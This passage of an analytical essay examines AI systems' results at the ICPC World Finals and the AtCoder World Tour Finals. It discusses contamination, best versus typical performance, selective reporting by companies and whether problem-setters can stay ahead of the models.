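| OpenAI's system | One live run, 20 submissions | 12 |

If V4-Pro's results on different problems are independent, its chance of solving all twelve with one program each is at most 1.3%, and it is that high only if every problem is equally difficult for the model. The single-program scores may also be too high, because V4-Pro and GLM 5.2 came out months after the problems became public. The teacher model for Nano and Ultra could also have been trained on them, as with the IOI 2025 problems. The problems were still new when OpenAI's and Google's systems attempted them.

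As on the IOI problems, the extra training helped Nano far more than Ultra. Nano's average rose from 2.0 problems to 6.1, while Ultra's rose only from 6.5 to 6.9. Drawing 200 programs and submitting ten raised the averages to 8.6 for Nano and 9.0 for Ultra. Four more rounds of correction added less than one problem each, and Ultra stopped improving after the second round.

Ficek and colleagues suggest that the scores levelled off because ICPC judges only accept or reject a program, which gives a model less to learn from than the IOI's subtask scores. The lack of partial credit is probably another reason, since it hides progress on problems the model never fully solves.

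The problems beyond the easiest nine also seem to have been much harder. Fourteen teams, from 4th to 17th place, solved exactly nine, so the NVIDIA systems stopped at roughly the same point as many strong human teams.

An average of 9.6 is 80% of twelve. If Ultra had an independent 80% chance on each problem, it would solve all twelve in about 7% of runs. The same average could also come from solving nine problems every time, a tenth in most runs and the last two never, which would rule out a full solve. The plateau fits this second pattern better, because further rounds should have kept adding solutions if Ultra had a reasonable chance on every problem.

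### Best results and typical results

A single program from a single model is a fair sample of that model's typical performance. But OpenAI's system could use the better of two models' programs on each problem, provided the experimental model picked the correct one, and it could try again after a rejection.

Suppose two models each have a 90% chance of solving each of twelve problems. Either alone would solve all twelve about 28% of the time. If they fail independently and the system always recognises a correct program, the pair would solve all twelve about 89% of the time. If they fail on exactly the same problems, the second model adds nothing. OpenAI's models evidently did not fail on exactly the same problems, since one of them solved a problem that the other had failed to solve. It is unclear how many the experimental model could have solved alone.

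GPT-5's score of eleven problems is likewise not what it would typically get by itself, because a second model chose among its programs. With one attempt per problem, it solved 67% of the set that Hadhoud and colleagues used, whose problems are generally easier than those of the World Finals. Users see a model's typical performance more often than its best. One user in the Codeforces discussion complained that the paid Pro version had failed to solve the first problem of a recent Division 1 round after more than 40 minutes, though this is only an anecdote.

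A forecaster who mixes the two kinds of result will misjudge the pace of progress. For example, a trend line from GPT-4's Codeforces rating of 392 to OpenAI's live run would exaggerate how much the models themselves had improved, because it would compare an average over many simulated contests with a best case.

### Results that companies don't announce

Companies also choose which results to publish. Suppose five laboratories enter a contest, each with a 13% chance of a full solve. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about even, and the public will probably hear about that one. The perfect score would be real, but it would suggest a much higher success rate than any of the five systems had.

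The effect on a trend is less obvious. Suppose that a laboratory's system improves by two problems a year, that each run scores within two problems of the average, with every whole number in that range equally likely, and that the laboratory announces only scores of nine or more:

| Year | True average | Share of runs announced | Average announced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0% | none |
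| Second | 8 | 40% | 9.5 |
| Third | 10 | 80% | 10.5 |

The public sees nothing in the first year and then a score that is 1.5 problems too high. After that, the announced scores rise only half as fast as the true average, because the laboratory publishes fewer lucky runs and more ordinary ones. Selective reporting can therefore make progress look sudden at first and then slower than it is. A growing number of entrants makes progress look faster, since the best of five runs tends to beat the best of two even if no system has improved.

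OpenAI and Google announced their results 13 days after the 2025 finals, when they already knew how they had done, and a company with a poor score could have stayed silent. There is no evidence that any company did so. Neither OpenAI nor Google has a published score for IOI 2026, and they may not have entered, or they may have entered and done badly. Organisers could remove this doubt by listing every AI entrant before a contest and publishing every score afterwards.

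Lin and Cheng also report that a similar version of Gemini reached gold-medal level on the 2023 and 2024 World Finals in internal studies, but they do not say how many problems it solved in either year. These results deserve less weight than the live run, because the problems were already public and a laboratory can repeat an internal test as often as it likes.

### The postponed 2026 finals

The next World Finals would be a good test of whether a system can repeat the full solve, but they have not yet taken place. ICPCNews had announced them for Dubai on 15–20 November 2026, and a draft of ICPC's *Schedule of Events* (2026) put the contest itself on 19 November. ICPC still listed the November dates in late August, but by 7 October it had changed the dates on the event's website to 4–9 April 2027 without explaining why.

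There are therefore no AI results from the 2026 finals, and OpenAI's twelve out of twelve is still the only announced case of an AI solving every problem during an ICPC World Finals. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* lists Google and OpenAI as ICPC sponsors, so AI systems may well attempt the new problems in April.

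## The AtCoder World Tour Finals, 2025 and 2026

Ten months after the full solve in Baku, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. No human finalist solved more than three. The system also won the heuristic division. A year earlier, OpenAI's model had finished second in that division to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho.

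The 2026 finals were harder for AI than most earlier contests. The organisers chose a heuristic task meant to help the human finalists, and two of the algorithm problems were unusually difficult even for AtCoder. The finals therefore give some idea of whether problem-setters can keep writing problems that are hard for the models.

### A task that nobody can fully solve

AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning* describes the only task in the 2025 heuristic final. A 30-by-30 grid contains 10 to 100 robots, each with its own destination. The program may first add walls and divide the robots into groups. It then gives commands, each moving one robot or a whole group one cell in some direction. A robot stays where it is if a wall or another robot blocks it. The aim is to bring every robot to its destination in as few commands as possible.

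Suppose three robots in different rows have to travel 10, 10 and 6 cells to the right. Moving them separately takes 26 commands. Moving them as a group takes only 10, if the program has put a wall just beyond the third robot's destination to stop it there. But that wall may get in the way of other robots, and with dozens of robots there are far too many combinations of walls, groups and commands to try.

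AtCoder scores each answer in two steps. The absolute score, where lower is better, is:

T + 100 × Σd_k

Here T is the number of commands and d_k is the number of cells between robot k's final position and its destination. AtCoder then compares this with the lowest absolute score that any competitor achieved on the same grid:

relative score = 10^9 × (lowest score) / (contestant's score)

If a program moves all the robots to their destinations in 200 commands and the best competitor needs 160, the program earns 80% of a billion points. If that competitor later needs only 100, the program's score falls to 50%, even though its answer hasn't changed.

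The final ranking adds up the relative scores on 2,000 grids, so the maximum is two trillion points. A contestant who has or ties the best answer on every grid gets the maximum, even if better answers exist. One can calculate a lower bound on the number of commands. If the longest trips any robot needs are 25 cells right, 22 left, 20 up and 27 down, at least 94 commands are necessary, because each command moves robots in only one direction. The true minimum could be well above 94, and finding it is not practical, so an answer with 160 commands might be nearly optimal or far from it.

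### Second place in 2025

Twelve people and OpenAI's model worked on the robot problem for ten hours on 16 July 2025. The model led for most of that time, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The Decoder reports that the model briefly lost the lead and regained it before Dębiak overtook it at the last moment.

Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for the model. These are about 91% and 83% of the maximum, so even the winner often had a worse answer than somebody else. Dębiak's score was 9.5% higher than the model's, which means, very roughly, that the model's program needed a tenth more commands than his.

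Dębiak had led by only 5.5% in the provisional ranking, which used 50 grids. Chance differences between the grids could explain the change. Some of the model's answers may also have timed out in the final tests, where AtCoder warns that programs run several percent slower.

Yoichi Iwata, who runs AtCoder's heuristic contests, said the model was excellent at raw optimisation but "fell short of human creativity", according to Tom's Hardware's *Human programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon* (2025). Dębiak, who had once worked for OpenAI, was more cautious, saying he could easily imagine a different problem on which AI would beat humans by a wide margin. His caution was sensible, because a heuristic final has only one task and a narrow win on it is weak evidence about the next one.

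### Measuring progress by rank

Heuristic tasks have no solve rate, so the obvious way to measure progress on them is to compare AI systems' programs with those of human contestants. ALE-Bench, a benchmark that the Japanese company Sakana AI developed with AtCoder, does this for 40 tasks from past contests. An AI system can test and revise its program as a contestant would. The benchmark then ranks the program's score against those of the original entrants.

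In Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, leading models of early 2025 performed at about the level of the top 50% of contestants after spending four hours improving their own programs. ALE-Agent, Sakana AI's harness for Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached the top 6.8%. It added advice on common techniques to the prompts and generated many different answers.

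The benchmark's tasks are old, so contamination is possible, but AtCoder has also let ALE-Agent enter several live contests:

| Contest | System | Place |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 46 | ALE-Agent | 154th |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 47, May 2025 | ALE-Agent | 21st of more than 1,000 |
| World Tour Finals, July 2025 | OpenAI's model | 2nd of 13 |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 58, December 2025 | ALE-Agent | 1st, ahead of 804 people |
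| World Tour Finals, July 2026 | OpenAI's system | 1st |

Much of ALE-Agent's strength came from how many revisions it could try. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises a program perhaps a dozen times in four hours, while an AI can revise it about 100 times. The agent was especially good at simulated annealing, a method that repeatedly changes an answer, keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a worse answer to avoid getting stuck. In 2025 it still did poorly in two-week contests and on tasks that called for other methods.

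The December win was more surprising. Contestants had to plan how to buy and upgrade machines that produce apples, machines that build those machines, and so on. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the task, had expected it to be difficult for language models because he thought a high score required insights from experiments. Sakana AI quotes him as "stunned" by the result. The agent had found a version of simulated annealing he had not anticipated, which rebuilt large parts of the plan at once. It made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, about 20 a minute, and the attempt cost about $1,300.

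Although ALE-Agent won a contest, its results over all its contests gave it a rating of 2592, which would have put it 66th among active users. The twelve finalists in AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) had ratings from 2904 to 3332. The agent's rating probably understated its strength by December, since it included results from earlier versions built on weaker models.

Heuristic scores may have no attainable ceiling, but once a system comes first, its rank can't show any further improvement. The same is true of the Codeforces rating of a system that always wins. The winning margin can still show improvement, but a 9.5% margin on the robot task isn't comparable with 9.5% on a task with a different scoring formula.

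### The 2026 heuristic final

For the 2026 final, the organisers chose a task designed to help humans, according to Understanding AI. The contest also ran over two days instead of ten hours. AtCoder offered a 600,000 yen Humanity Prevails Award to anyone who won a division and beat the AI.

The choice of task didn't work, and Dębiak wrote that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors". Asked about the margin, he guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match the system's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. The extra time people would need is an appealing measure for such contests because it can keep growing after a system reaches first place. It would be more convincing if somebody let the finalists continue and recorded whether and when they caught up.

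Dębiak, the only person to beat OpenAI's model in 2025, apparently did not compete in 2026, since he was not among the twelve finalists AtCoder profiled. terry_u16, the human runner-up in 2025, returned but had finished behind the model that year. Dębiak's absence probably made little difference to the result, given his own estimate of the gap.

### Seven hours on five problems

The algorithm final took place the next day. Each of the five problems had a definite answer, and contestants learned during the contest whether the judge had accepted their programs. Dębiak followed the contest on X, and The Decoder reported on it using his posts. He explained that AtCoder's final onsite problems tend to take a lot of thought but relatively little code, and that problems D and E were exceptionally hard even by that standard.

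| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Human finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved quickly | Solved |
| B | 900 | Solved quickly | Solved |
| C | 1,500 | Solved quickly | Nobody solved it |
| D | 2,500 | Solved after about three hours | Solved |
| E | 2,500 | Solved last | Nobody solved it |

After two hours, the system had made several failed attempts at D and E, and no human had solved more than one problem. The system solved D about an hour later and eventually solved E, for a total of 8,300 points. The runner-up, tour1st, scored 4,300. No human solved C or E, so given AtCoder's point values, tour1st must have solved A, B and D.

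At least one person solved D, which held up the system for three hours, while nobody solved C, which the system finished quickly. C wasn't necessarily harder for people than D, since a finalist with limited time might have skipped it because D was worth 1,000 points more.

Dębiak thought the system's long effort showed a change in how AI approaches such problems. Earlier systems either found a correct solution quickly or got nowhere, he said, while this one could make progress over hours. If he is right, results from short runs will underestimate what a system can do with more time. After two hours, the solve rate was 60%, and there was no sign that the system could solve the last two problems.

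### Testing Minaiev's expectations

Shortly before the system solved E, Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said on the contest's livestream that he had expected it to solve everything. But he also said that D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen, and that six months earlier OpenAI's models could not have solved most of the set.

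His expectation of a full solve came true, but it deserves only modest credit as a forecast. He described it well into the contest, when the system had probably solved four of the five problems, and he gave no probability. But he admitted that the contest had surprised him, which makes it less likely that he was rewriting his earlier view to fit the result.

The reasoning behind the expectation was less accurate. In tests on earlier contests, the system had typically solved every problem in under an hour. If the new problems had been similar, it would have finished with about six hours to spare. Instead, it still had two problems left to solve after two hours, and it succeeded partly because the contest was long.

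AtCoder's own figures suggest that the 2026 set was harder. The *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* (2025), on AtCoder's site, lasted five hours and its hardest problem was worth 2,000 points. The 2026 contest lasted seven hours and had two problems worth 2,500. The same person, maroonrk, wrote both sets. Minaiev could not have foreseen this from more successful tests on old contests, because they could only measure how the system did on problems of the old difficulty.

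Outsiders can't yet check his statement about the previous six months. OpenAI could test it by giving the five problems to a model from January 2026 under the same conditions, but it doesn't appear to have published such a test. The statement fits what happened in 2025, when OpenAI entered only the heuristic division. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's models were not good enough for the algorithm division.

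If Minaiev is right, OpenAI's models would have failed on at least three of these five AtCoder problems in January, four months after the full solve at the ICPC. Half a year later, they solved all five. The first full solve would therefore have been a poor guide to performance on AtCoder's hardest problems, and a forecaster who relied on the January models' failures would have been too pessimistic about July.

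Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small harness to increase test-time compute and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of full marks in Vals AI's olympiad test, so users of released models from the same generation should not expect them to repeat the Tokyo result.

### Whether setters can keep ahead

A problem-setter can try to exploit models' weaknesses or write harder problems. Exploiting weaknesses has a poor record at AtCoder, where AI won both on Nochide's apple-machine task and on the task chosen to suit people in 2026. Setters may correctly identify a step that a model finds difficult but not foresee that the model can avoid it, as ALE-Agent did.

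Making problems harder is a more dependable method. Under the Elo formula used earlier, a system rated 800 points above a problem's difficulty has a 99% chance of solving it. If the two hardest problems in a set are at that level, and success on each is independent, the system solves both 98% of the time. Raising both difficulties by 400 points lowers that chance to 83%, and raising them by another 400 lowers it to 25%. The formula is only a rough guide for models, but it shows how a setter could cancel a large improvement by making two problems harder.

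This has limits, because a contest still has to rank people. If A and B had been as hard for people as E, only D would have separated the human finalists in 2026, and most of them might have scored nothing. Setters also need a correct solution to each problem, so they can't use a famous unsolved question. They still have a lot of freedom within these limits, because they can start from an unusual idea and build a problem around it over several weeks, while contestants have to find the idea in a few hours.

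An AI system solved every problem in the 2026 algorithm final within seven hours, and that result will stand even if the 2027 problems are harder. No number of perfect scores could fully confirm the broader claim that AI can solve every problem in every future final. A single unsolved problem would count against that claim, though perhaps only until a newer model solved it.

Forecasters can avoid much of this difficulty by naming the contest, the time limit and the system's resources in advance. Requiring full solves in several consecutive finals would test reliability better, but these finals take place only once a year. By the time there were five results, the models and the setters' methods would probably have changed a great deal.

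### What contestants and organisers expect

At the 2026 award ceremony, the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for each division. Understanding AI's article concluded that this was probably humans' last realistic chance to beat top AI models in a programming competition. That seems likely for contests that don't limit an AI's computing power, though an AI could still fail to solve every problem if the problems were harder.

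Before the contest, the finalists differed in how they viewed the prospect of losing to an AI. nikaj gave "Not letting AI win" as an aim. Asked which competitive programmers they respected, yosupo, who had come second to ALE-Agent in December, said that ChatGPT Pro had joined the list.

AtCoder still holds contests for humans. Sakana AI, which had helped AtCoder write rules on AI use, argued that the heuristic contests should remain a place where people enjoy competing and improve their skills. When contestants registered for Heuristic Contest 59, AtCoder asked for their views on the rules for generative AI. In Heuristic Contest 66, in June 2026, AtCoder still restricted some uses of generative AI, and it counted the results towards qualification for the 2027 World Tour Finals.
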